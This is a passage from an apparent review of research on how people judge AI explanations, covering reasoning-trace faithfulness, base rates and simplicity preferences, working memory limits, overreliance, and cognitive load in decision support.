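Here "answer" is the final answer the model originally gave. To estimate each probability, the researchers had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the same answer. In a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake, one about the problem's setup and one about a point's coordinates. The first did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a sign error, even though the two sentences look equally important.

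Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. Nobody has yet tested people on this version of the task.

They also found that important steps are rarer in easy problems, including the school maths problems that Levy and colleagues used. On an easy problem, the model often reaches the same answer whatever it writes along the way. Readers might therefore do better on hard problems, where the written steps influence the answer more.

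*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that a small model's answers to one family of problems largely depended on its written reasoning steps. Editing a step in the text changed the answer in 88% of cases. A more direct test, which intervened on the model's internal representation of the step, gave a lower figure. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points. An even smaller model depended on its written steps much less. Readers cannot see such differences between models in the text.

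When people do check long reasoning texts, they look in different places. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some started with the model's plan, some started with its main assumptions, and some looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several could not connect premises with conclusions once the model started to correct itself.

A reader who knows the subject can still check whether the written steps are valid, without knowing how the model works. A mistake in the steps shows that they don't justify the answer, but the answer may still be right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that wrote faulty steps and still reached the correct answer, which suggests that they also used computations they hadn't written down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models were trained on school maths problems paired with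 the reasoning for unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid line of reasoning, yet they solved 82% of problems similar to those in their training, so a reader who rejected every answer with invalid reasoning would have rejected mostly correct answers.

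## How probable the reader thinks the cited cause is

Readers can also misjudge a cause by looking only at how well it fits the evidence and forgetting how common it is.

### Base rates and fit

In the ECHO network without the ferritin result, thyroid disease beat iron deficiency because it explains the patient's weight gain as well as her fatigue. But suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of women her age are iron-deficient and only 2% have an underactive thyroid. Suppose also that 90% of the women with thyroid disease are tired and have gained weight, compared with 30% of the iron-deficient women, whose weight gain has other causes. To keep the arithmetic simple, no woman has both diseases, and every woman with both symptoms has one disease or the other.

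Of 1,000 such women, 20 have thyroid disease, and 18 of these have both symptoms. Another 200 are iron-deficient, and 60 of these have both symptoms. Of the 78 women with both symptoms, 23% have thyroid disease and 77% are iron-deficient.

Bayes' rule, which Yang and colleagues applied to heatmaps, gives the same result:

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'} P(E \mid C')\,P(C')}$$

Here $C$ is a cause and $E$ is the evidence. $P(C)$ is the base rate of the cause, which psychologists also call the prior probability. $P(E \mid C)$, the likelihood, is how probable the evidence is if the cause is present, so it measures how well the cause fits the evidence. $P(C \mid E)$, the posterior probability, is how probable the cause is given the evidence. For thyroid disease, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.23.

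A reader who considers only how well each cause fits the symptoms compares 0.9 with 0.3 and gives thyroid disease a probability of 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. That reader would probably reject the AI's explanation because it leaves out the weight gain, even though iron deficiency is more than three times as likely as thyroid disease. Leaving out a symptom weakens the explanation, but not enough to outweigh a tenfold difference in base rates.

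With two rival causes, it is easier to use odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The symptoms triple the odds of thyroid disease against iron deficiency from 1:10 to 3:10, so iron deficiency is still more likely. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) gives an example in which the evidence does outweigh the base rates. A plane has crashed because either its landing system failed or its wings and engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the odds favour the landing system by 1,000 to 1. But black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If a double failure would certainly produce both the smoke and the crash, and a landing system failure would produce both only once in 10,000 cases, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the double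 failure.

Some evidence suggests that people do judge a cause only by how well it fits the evidence. Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gave each of 671 students one short problem. In one version, urn A contains 67% white balls and urn B contains only white balls. Someone picks an urn and draws a white ball from it. The base rate, which here is the chance of picking urn B, was 25%, 50% or 75%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of urn B after the draw is 33% with the lowest base rate and 82% with the highest. Students rated from 1 to 7 how probable, well confirmed and true the urn B hypothesis was. But across this problem and two similar ones, about a knee injury and a taxi, the average rating was 3.45 with the lowest base rate and 3.48 with the highest. Fit had a large effect on the ratings.

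In the same team's other experiment, people did use their sense of what is probable. The 237 participants read reports of invented studies and rated hypotheses as explanations of the results. Hypotheses that most people find believable, such as that coffee causes high blood pressure, averaged 5.08 out of 7. Less believable ones, such as that eating pizza causes immunity to flu, averaged 3.95. The size of the difference reported in each study did not significantly affect the ratings. People may therefore use a probability they already believe more readily than a percentage they read. If so, adding "20% of women your age are iron-deficient" to an AI explanation might do little for a patient, even though a doctor who knows this from experience would use it.

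### One disease or two

Readers often don't know the base rates, so they need another way to judge what is probable. Lombrozo ran four experiments with students to test whether people use the number of causes. In the basic story, the student is a doctor on the planet Zorg, and a patient has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. Of two other diseases, one always causes the sore minttels and the other always causes the spots. The single disease and the pair both fully explain the symptoms, so only the base rates can make one explanation more probable than the other.

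In Experiment 1, one group of students was not told how common the diseases were, and 96% of them found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. Another group chose between two single diseases that each caused both symptoms, one present in about 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other in about 73, and 92% chose the more common one. Preferring one disease to two was reasonable, because if three diseases are about equally rare, having a particular one is more likely than having both of the others.

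Experiment 2 removed that justification by giving 144 students the base rate of each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other, so the pair was ten times as probable as the single disease. Experiment 3 repeated four of the eight versions with 108 students, who watched 75 aliens take a test for each disease, a few at a time on a screen, instead of receiving numbers.

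| Odds of one disease against two | Probability of one disease, if one of the explanations is true | Chose one disease, Experiment 2 | Chose one disease, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo summarized the choices in Experiment 2 with a logistic regression, which amounts to

$$\ln\frac{\text{share choosing one}}{\text{share choosing two}} = 1.31 + 0.80\,\ln\frac{P(\text{one})}{P(\text{two})}$$

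If the shares had matched the probabilities, the constant would have been 0 and the slope 1. The slope did not differ significantly from 1, so as a group the students gave the base rates about the right weight. But the constant corresponds to a bias of about 4 to 1 toward the single disease (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), so the base rates had to favour two diseases by roughly that much for the two explanations to have equal shares. In Experiment 3 the bias was about 2 to 1.

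The head start is a pattern in the group's choices and may not hold for any one student. Each student made only one choice, so the figures could come from a mixture of students who worked out the odds and chose the more probable explanation, and students who did not work out the odds. Most could have worked them out, since 69% solved a similar probability problem afterwards, but those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose two diseases.

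After choosing an explanation, the students in Experiment 3 estimated how common each disease was. Their estimates were accurate on average, except that students who chose the disease that causes both symptoms overestimated how common it was. That disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the odds were 1 to 2 against it, students who chose it put its frequency at 19%, and the others put it at 8%. When the odds were 1 to 10, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The difference at 1 to 10 was not significant on its own, but the difference was significant when the two conditions were combined. Estimates for the other diseases did not depend on which explanation students had chosen.

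Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation inflated the students' estimates. But some students may have misjudged the frequency while watching the aliens and chosen the single disease for that reason. Lombrozo replies that such mistakes should have appeared whatever the odds, not only where the single disease was improbable. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the students picked their own explanations. A stronger test would assign explanations at random, which is easy with AI explanations because the system supplies them.

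The preference was easy to reduce in Experiment 4. At odds of 2 to 3, 61% had chosen the single disease in Experiment 2. Lombrozo kept those odds but told students how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Students could then see that 73 aliens had the relevant pair and 50 had the single disease, and only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a weaker effect, with 46% choosing the single disease, which was not significantly below 61%. People seem to struggle mainly with working out how often two things happen together. An AI explanation could include that figure, although these experiments did not test AI explanations.

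### Simplicity as a cue to probability

One account of these results is that people use simplicity as evidence of probability when they have nothing better. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested which terms of Bayes' rule simplicity affects. They gave 233 adults stories like Treda's without base rates and asked for estimates in percent. On average, participants estimated that 33% of aliens had the single disease and 23% had the pair of diseases. They also estimated that 81% of aliens with the single disease would have both symptoms, compared with 66% of aliens with the pair.

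Participants who judged posterior probability rated the single disease 35 points higher than the pair. When Vrantsidis and Lombrozo controlled for each person's estimates of base rate and fit, a gap of 28 points remained. They interpret the remaining gap as a direct effect of simplicity, in which people skip the calculation and treat the simpler explanation as more probable.

The size of that direct effect is doubtful. If the two explanations are the only possibilities, Bayes' rule applied to the average estimates gives the single disease 64% and the pair 36%, a gap of 28 points without any preference for simplicity. The statistical model added the contributions of base rate and fit, while Bayes' rule multiplies them and divides by a total. Some of the gap that the model attributes to simplicity may therefore come from ordinary probabilistic reasoning.

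A comparison with their second study is more convincing. Another 233 people received the first group's estimates as facts, so they no longer had to guess. The remaining gap in judged probability fell by about half, to 13 points. Among people who rated how satisfying the explanations were, the gap hardly changed, from 28 points in the first study to 24 in the second. People seem to rely less on simplicity to judge probability once they have better information, but they still find simple explanations satisfying.

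A later paper by the same researchers proposes that people prefer fewer causes partly because they ignore absent ones. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, use the example of an old clock that runs slow and skips hours. Either misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, or worn gears cause one and a winding malfunction the other. Strictly, the simple explanation is that the clock has misplaced spring-plugs and neither of the other faults. With three independent faults that are equally common, the probabilities before anyone observes the clock are:

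| Each fault is present in | Absent faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | Ignored | 20% | 4% |
| 20% of clocks | Included | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| 80% of clocks | Ignored | 80% | 64% |
| 80% of clocks | Included | 3.2% | 12.8% |

A single fault is more probable than two when faults are rare, whether or not the reader takes the absent faults into account. When faults are common, a clock with only one is unusual, so a reader who takes the absent faults into account should prefer two.

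The 291 participants compared explanations that explicitly mentioned the absent faults. About half of them judged which explanation was more likely once both problems had appeared. On a scale from −5 to 5, this group favoured the single fault by 1.84 points when faults were rare. They still favoured it by 1.13 points when faults were common, although they should then have preferred two faults. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify the answer patterns of 96 people in this group. Of these, 43% consistently answered as if they ignored absences and 14% as if they included them. The other participants judged how likely the explanations were before anyone had observed a problem. They favoured the single fault by 0.82 points when faults were rare. When faults were common, they had no significant preference, although they too should have preferred two faults.

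A follow-up used a scenario in which the absence of other causes clearly mattered. A factory had used exactly four ounces of oil. Machine A needs four ounces and machines B and C need two each, so refilling A explains the total only if nobody refilled B or C. This scenario reduced people's unwarranted preference for a single cause. Most diseases are rare, so a doctor who ignores the absent ones will seldom favour the wrong diagnosis for that reason. Ignoring absent causes should matter more when an AI diagnoses faults in old machines, where several parts are usually worn.

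### When people accept more complex explanations

Johnson and colleagues argue that simplicity has opposite effects on the two judgments that Bayes' rule combines. People think a single cause is more common because fewer things have to happen at once, but they think two causes fit the evidence better because they offer more ways for the symptoms to arise. In a version of the story with elves, the researchers asked one group whether a randomly met elf was more likely to have one disease or two. On a scale from −5 to 5, people favoured the elf with one disease by 2.19 points. Another group judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, and favoured the elf with two diseases by 1.41 points.

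If this account is right, the preference for one cause should weaken when causes produce their effects only some of the time, because the fit is in doubt only in those cases. In the next study, the preference was 3.81 points when diseases always caused their symptoms. It fell to 3.00 when each disease of the pair caused its symptom 90% of the time, and to about 2.5 at 80% or 70%. Johnson and colleagues set the single disease's probabilities so that both explanations fitted about equally well. At 90%, for example, the pair would produce both symptoms about 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they had the single disease cause both symptoms 80% of the time too.

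The preference for one disease did not change between 80% and 70%. If participants had simply been drawn to the pair by its higher percentages, that preference should have kept falling as the difference between the percentages grew. Real diseases don't always produce their symptoms either, so people would probably prefer a single disease less strongly in a medical explanation than they did in the original alien stories.

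The preference for single causes also depended on the subject. When causes always produced their effects, people favoured single causes by 2.76 points for physical events, such as disturbances in ultraviolet waves, and by 1.81 points for social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a general belief that social events have more causes. If the same holds for AI explanations, readers would accept several causes more readily when an AI explains why someone is likely to stay unemployed than when it explains why a machine broke down.

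Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people thought a single disease fitted the symptoms better than two diseases did, while Johnson and colleagues found the reverse. A supplementary study by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to what the wording implies about whether symptoms occur together. Suppose every disease causes each of its symptoms 80% of the time. Two diseases with one symptom each then produce both symptoms in 64% of cases. A single disease with both symptoms also produces them together in 64% of cases if they are independent, but in 80% if they always appear together. Readers' judgements of fit may therefore be more sensible than a fixed rule in favour of simplicity or complexity.

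*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) proposes a third account, that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. The paper was partly a response to Zemla and colleagues, who had found that when people read answers to real questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, they preferred the ones that gave more reasons. In Lim and Oppenheimer's first study, 286 people read short stories, such as one about a university that had a great year, with either one piece of good news or three. People expected a satisfying explanation to be somewhat more complex when there were three pieces (5.59 on a 9-point scale) than when there was one (4.95). Mixing good and bad news also raised the expected complexity by a similar amount, even though the number of details stayed the same.

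When Lim and Oppenheimer had other people write explanations, those for the longer stories used more words and raters judged them more complex, but they did not name significantly more causes (1.29 on average, compared with 1.26). Another 523 people then rated how satisfied they were with some of these explanations. Each additional point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the longer stories and 0.24 for the shorter ones. People therefore preferred more complex explanations in both cases, and how well an explanation's complexity matched the event affected only the strength of that preference.

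These results conflict less with the alien experiments than they appear to, because "complex" has two meanings here. Lombrozo measured complexity by the number of causes. In Lim and Oppenheimer's work, the explanations that participants found more satisfying mostly gave more detail about one or two causes. The AI's paragraph about iron, ferritin, haemoglobin and oxygen is detailed but names only one underlying cause. It could therefore appeal to readers for both reasons, which is a reason to be careful about treating their satisfaction as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

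### Why the most probable cause may not be the best explanation

The psychologist Denis Hilton pointed out that the most probable cause is often not the best explanation. Lim and Oppenheimer give the example of saying that the San Francisco 49ers lost the 2020 Super Bowl because they scored fewer points. This explanation is certainly true, but nobody would find it satisfying.

Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared people's explanations with four computer models. Two of the models rank explanations by their posterior probability. Another, called Most Relevant Explanation, asks how much better a hypothesis $h$ predicts the evidence than all its rivals do:

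$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{P(E \mid h)}{\sum_{h' \neq h} P(E \mid h')}$$

The fourth, the Causal Explanation Tree, selects the causes that make the most difference to what happened. People either wrote their own explanations of an event, such as an alien's fever, or rated the researchers' explanations. In both experiments, the two models that do not rank by posterior probability matched people's judgements better. This supports Hilton's point, although probability may not be the only reason. One of the other two models has to specify the state of every unobserved factor, so its explanations include many details that people would leave out.

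With the invented figures for the tired patient, Most Relevant Explanation scores thyroid disease at 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and iron deficiency at 0.33. A doctor could therefore reasonably think that thyroid disease explains the symptoms better but that iron deficiency is more likely.

Colombo and colleagues found a similar distinction among the students who judged the urns. Drawing a black ball proves the urn was A, while drawing a white one only makes B more likely. The students rated the hypothesis as much more probable and true in the first case, but about equally explanatory in both. Someone studying AI explanations therefore can't take a high rating for "this explains the output well" as evidence that the reader thinks the cited cause is probable.

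### How an explanation changes the probability

Thinking up possible explanations for an event can also make it seem more likely, as Derek Koehler found in the 1990s. Lombrozo cites this alongside a related result by Tversky and Kahneman. People thought it more probable that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with it than that the United States would break off relations at all. The first can't be more probable, because the second includes it, but the invasion supplies a reason for the break.

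An explanation should raise a reader's estimate of a probability only if the reader learns something from it. A doctor who learns from the AI's explanation that the patient's ferritin is low has good reason to think iron deficiency more likely. But the sentences about haemoglobin and oxygen only repeat what every doctor knows. If they raise the doctor's estimate further, the increase comes from having a good story, as in Koehler's finding. It is not yet known whether doctors respond to AI explanations in this way.

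There is some direct evidence that AI explanations change laypeople's beliefs about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned which nine factors an AI had used to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

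Some of the factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary, while others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high one. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The second question was meant to measure belief that the factor actually causes higher pay.

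People who saw the counterfactual explanations recommended the factors significantly more strongly than either of the other groups. Knowing only the AI's prediction did not significantly change the recommendations, but it did raise people's expectation that the factors go along with higher salaries. The explanations did not significantly raise that expectation further. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations specifically changed beliefs about causes. Such a change is unjustified if the AI has learned only correlations.

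Each group had only about 30 people, so the explanations may also have changed expectations by too little for the experiment to detect. The explanations did give people more information about the AI, because each one implied that a single factor was enough to change its prediction. But that information is only about the AI, so it isn't a good reason to buy Tom a plant.

In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes, which weakened the effect of the explanations on causal beliefs. Such a note is easy to add to any counterfactual explanation, though readers who see it every day may stop noticing it.

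An explanation can change what a reader believes about the world, and the next explanation from the same system will then fit those beliefs better. This complicates the check for external coherence. For example, a reader who has accepted that office plants raise salaries will not find it odd when the AI cites an office plant again.

### Measuring judged probability

The experiments above measured judged probability in different ways, and the choice of measure can affect the result.

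| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which explanation a person prefers | Hides how strong the preference is |
| Scale between two explanations | How much more probable one seems than the other | Hides whether both seem improbable |
| Separate percentages | How probable each explanation seems | People may differ on whether both can be true |
| Percentages that must add up to 100 | How people divide probability among the options | Leaves no room for other causes |
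| Frequency in a population | The base rate a person believes in | Says nothing about the case at hand |
| Strength of a recommendation | Belief in a real effect | Also depends on costs and caution |
| Estimates before and after reading | The change in one person's belief | The first question can influence the second answer |

Forced choice is quick and close to what a doctor eventually has to do. But it doesn't measure confidence, so the 61% of students who chose the single disease could have been nearly sure or almost undecided. Percentages avoid this problem and work directly in Bayes' rule, if people can use them correctly. When Johnson and colleagues asked for the probabilities of three explanations, which should have added up to 100%, they excluded 60 of 159 participants for failing memory questions or giving totals too far from 100%.

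The wording of the question matters as much as the format. The students in Lombrozo's study chose the single disease slightly less often when asked for the most likely explanation, though the difference was not significant. In Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's second study, where participants knew the base rates, simplicity affected satisfaction nearly twice as much as it affected judged probability. Researchers who want to know what readers believe about a cause should therefore ask how probable it is.

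Asking about frequencies helps separate the base rate from the judgement of a case. "How many of 100 tired women aged 42 are iron-deficient?" is about the population, while "How likely is it that this patient is iron-deficient?" is about the posterior probability. Someone who hears only the second question may answer with the base rate, or with how well iron deficiency fits the case.

Asking readers how probable the cause is both before and after they read an AI explanation would show most directly how it changes their beliefs. Tešić and Hahn compared different groups, and Lombrozo asked for frequencies only after the students had chosen an explanation, so neither measured a change within one person. But asking beforehand reminds readers of base rates they might otherwise have ignored. Researchers could measure this effect by asking only half of the readers beforehand and comparing the two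 groups' answers afterward.

In the medical case, readers could first estimate how common iron deficiency is, and how often a ferritin value as low as the patient's occurs with and without it. Suppose a reader answers 20%, 80% and 5% respectively. By Bayes' rule, once this reader learns of the low value, they should put the probability of iron deficiency at 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. Some readers would see only the ferritin result, and others would see the full explanation. If readers who gave these same estimates average 80% with the result alone and 95% with the explanation, the account of haemoglobin has added 15 points that their own estimates don't justify.

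The researchers could then ask the reader again how many of 100 tired 42-year-old women are iron-deficient. One patient's record provides almost no evidence about that number, so a higher answer than before would mean that the explanation had also raised the reader's estimate of the base rate.

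## How attention and working memory limit the check

Knowledge and a good sense of probability only help readers who have enough attention and working memory left to use them. A doctor may know that an underactive thyroid causes weight gain, and roughly how common the condition is, but still accept the iron explanation because they forgot about the weight gain while reading about ferritin and haemoglobin.

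### The cost of comparing claims

The iron explanation makes four claims, one each about ferritin, haemoglobin, oxygen and fatigue. To be sure that no two claims conflict, a reader has to compare each one with every other. For $n$ claims, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

because each claim pairs with $n-1$ others, and counting this way includes every pair twice. Four claims make 6 pairs, but ten make 45, so an explanation two and a half times as long takes more than seven times as many comparisons.

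Some contradictions involve three claims. Suppose a longer explanation stated that low ferritin always lowers haemoglobin, that this patient's ferritin is low, and that her haemoglobin is normal. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. The number of groups of three to check rises from 4 in an explanation with four claims to 120 in one with ten.

Working memory holds only a few items at once. A written explanation stays on the screen, so the reader doesn't have to memorize it, but they still have to hold two conflicting claims in mind together to notice the conflict. One of the claims may be in the patient's record, in another window. Rereading reduces how much the reader has to remember, but it takes time.

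Readers don't compare every pair of claims. In the model of reading that Frick and Schüler summarize, they test only the links that come to mind. A doctor may also treat the whole chain from ferritin to oxygen as one familiar fact, which leaves fewer claims to compare. The formula therefore gives the number of comparisons in a thorough check, which is more than readers ordinarily make. That number grows so quickly that a thorough check becomes unrealistic even for a two-paragraph chatbot answer, which can easily contain ten claims.

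Checking an explanation against the AI's other behaviour takes even more memory, because the reader must also remember earlier explanations. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) counted what a reader has to remember when an AI predicts house prices and the explanation gives a factor for each feature, such as $17,000 per bathroom. The last column applies their formulas to four features, two groups of houses and 100 houses.

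| Type of explanation | Factors to remember | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One set of factors for all houses | $n$ | 4 |
| A separate set for each of $k$ groups | $kn$ | 8 |
| A basic set, plus changes for unusual houses | at most $kn$ | 8 or fewer |
| A separate set for each of $N$ houses | $Nn$ | 400 |

A single set of factors for all houses is the easiest to remember but describes the AI least faithfully. Giving each house its own set is the most faithful option, but people can't remember that many factors. As a compromise, Bo and colleagues propose a basic set with changes for some houses. In their example, a bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of an ordinary house and a further $51,000 in a large one. The explanation leaves out any factor that hardly changes.

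### Overload, distraction and unwillingness

Readers can fail to check an explanation for three reasons. The explanation may be too much to take in. They may be distracted, as a doctor might be by a full waiting room or a ringing phone. Or they may be able to concentrate and have plenty of time, but decide that checking isn't worth the effort. A shorter explanation would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't remove distractions or make readers more willing to check.

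*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) separates cognitive load from engagement in a similar way. In its framework, engagement starts with the decision and depends on whether people have the motivation, opportunity and ability to look for an explanation. Cognitive load comes later, when they read the explanation. In one scenario, a bank refuses Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, a loan to renovate her home. She has always been careful with money, so the refusal surprises her and she asks the bank's chatbot for the reasons. Someone like Jane is clearly engaged, but a complete list of reasons could still overload her.

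An overloaded reader and an indifferent one both miss the error, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting missed errors alone.

### Whether people read closely

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that their participants did not always read the AI's explanations. They had assumed otherwise, as researchers do in many experiments on AI explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and tuition debts. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group got no explanations. The others saw which details had most influenced the AI's suggestion, highlighted in the table, shown in a bar chart or described in a text.

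In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues came to doubt their first conclusion, that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. Random clicking should have made the fastest answers the least accurate, but first choices made in under two seconds were right 65% of the time, the same as those that took more than 20 seconds. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case. Everyone who saw it had already chosen the correct answer, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers now think they hid the instruction too well, but they also acknowledge that people recruited online may be unsuitable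 for this kind of study.

A participant who noticed the instruction could also have taken it for a mistake and ignored it, because it asked for a plainly wrong answer. The 87% figure is therefore good evidence that most people don't act on every sentence of an explanation, but it doesn't measure how many readers would miss a contradiction in a case they found difficult.

Across the whole study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of cases. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people look closely only if they have a reason to question the AI. If so, a doctor who already suspected iron deficiency would read the iron explanation least carefully, even though it would be just as incomplete.

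More time did not necessarily mean better checking. Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time people took to make their final choice, while the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it. The text also made people much more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

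### When checking is worth the effort

Such results can make it seem that people are simply too lazy or too trusting to check an AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs of checking against the benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. They can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so they will check only if it pays. A simple way to write this is that people check when

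$$p \times d \times V > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the probability that a check would catch and correct the error, $V$ is the value of a right answer, and $C$ is the time and effort the check takes. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a check always corrects the error, checking an answer worth one cent gains 0.2 cents on average, which hardly justifies spending two minutes on it. Checking an answer worth 50 cents gains 10 cents on average.

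In many earlier experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance, which is how often people accept wrong advice. This account suggests that they failed because checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the meal's ingredients. To check it, they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

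Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). The account predicts the results for small and large mazes, because anyone can solve a small maze unaided, while following a line through a large one saves a lot of searching. But the researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes. They suggest it didn't appear because these mazes were not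 hard enough, which is plausible, but they could not have known that beforehand.

In the second experiment, the AI's path appeared as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". People who read these directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The list contained the same information as the drawn path, but people had to trace every step through the maze to use it. The comparison was not fully randomized, because the researchers recruited the group that read directions later and compared it with participants from the first experiment.

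A third, exploratory experiment made errors easier to see by turning the path blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people do not follow an AI they know to be wrong. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the blue line appeared only when the AI had made a mistake, so it worked as an alarm. Designers of a medical AI could not add such an alarm unless the system could already detect its own errors.

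The fourth experiment varied the benefit of checking by paying 114 participants one cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half. A fifth experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to 76 participants, who valued them more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

Together, the experiments make a good case that overreliance depends partly on how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from it. Mazes are unusually favourable for checking, however, because a line through a wall is wrong whatever the reader knows, and the error is always visible in the explanation. The iron explanation's weakness is that it omits the weight gain, which the doctor can discover only by going back to the record. The explanation doesn't make this any easier. A version that listed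 the symptoms iron deficiency doesn't account for would reduce the check to reading one line.

Designers can also make the check harder to skip, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

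### What explanations do to load

An explanation may increase people's cognitive load because it gives them more to read, but it can also reduce load by doing part of the work for them. Three studies that measured load had different results.

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial drop in cognitive load when people received explanations. The study was about Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for a machine's best settings by trying some, modelling the results and choosing what to try next. The machine was an imaginary egg cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass and the altitude. The AI recommended settings that were slightly off, and 213 participants had five attempts to correct them and produce a soft-boiled egg. They cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with explanations of which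 settings to change and within what range.

With explanations, 54% of the eggs came out perfect, compared with 29% without. Participants rated their load on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Average mental demand fell from 65 to 59 out of 100 and effort from 64 to 58. The format of the explanation (a bar chart, a set of rules or a text worded by GPT-4) made no significant difference.

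The explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of these improvements. The explanations also partly gave away the solution. They were always truthful, so participants had no errors to look for. The finding that format made no difference may not extend to longer texts, because the written explanations were only about two sentences long.

The overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly, even though mental demand and effort fell. One possible reason is that the researchers added participants' ratings of their own performance to the total without reversing them. Those ratings rose by 17 points, which would have cancelled most of the combined 20-point fall in mental demand, effort and frustration.

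Stress rose in Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Twenty-eight clinicians, mostly radiologists, judged whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They worked alone at first. In four further stages, they saw the AI's diagnosis, then also the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally that location with areas of high and low confidence marked. After each stage, they answered two NASA-TLX questions, about mental demand and stress.

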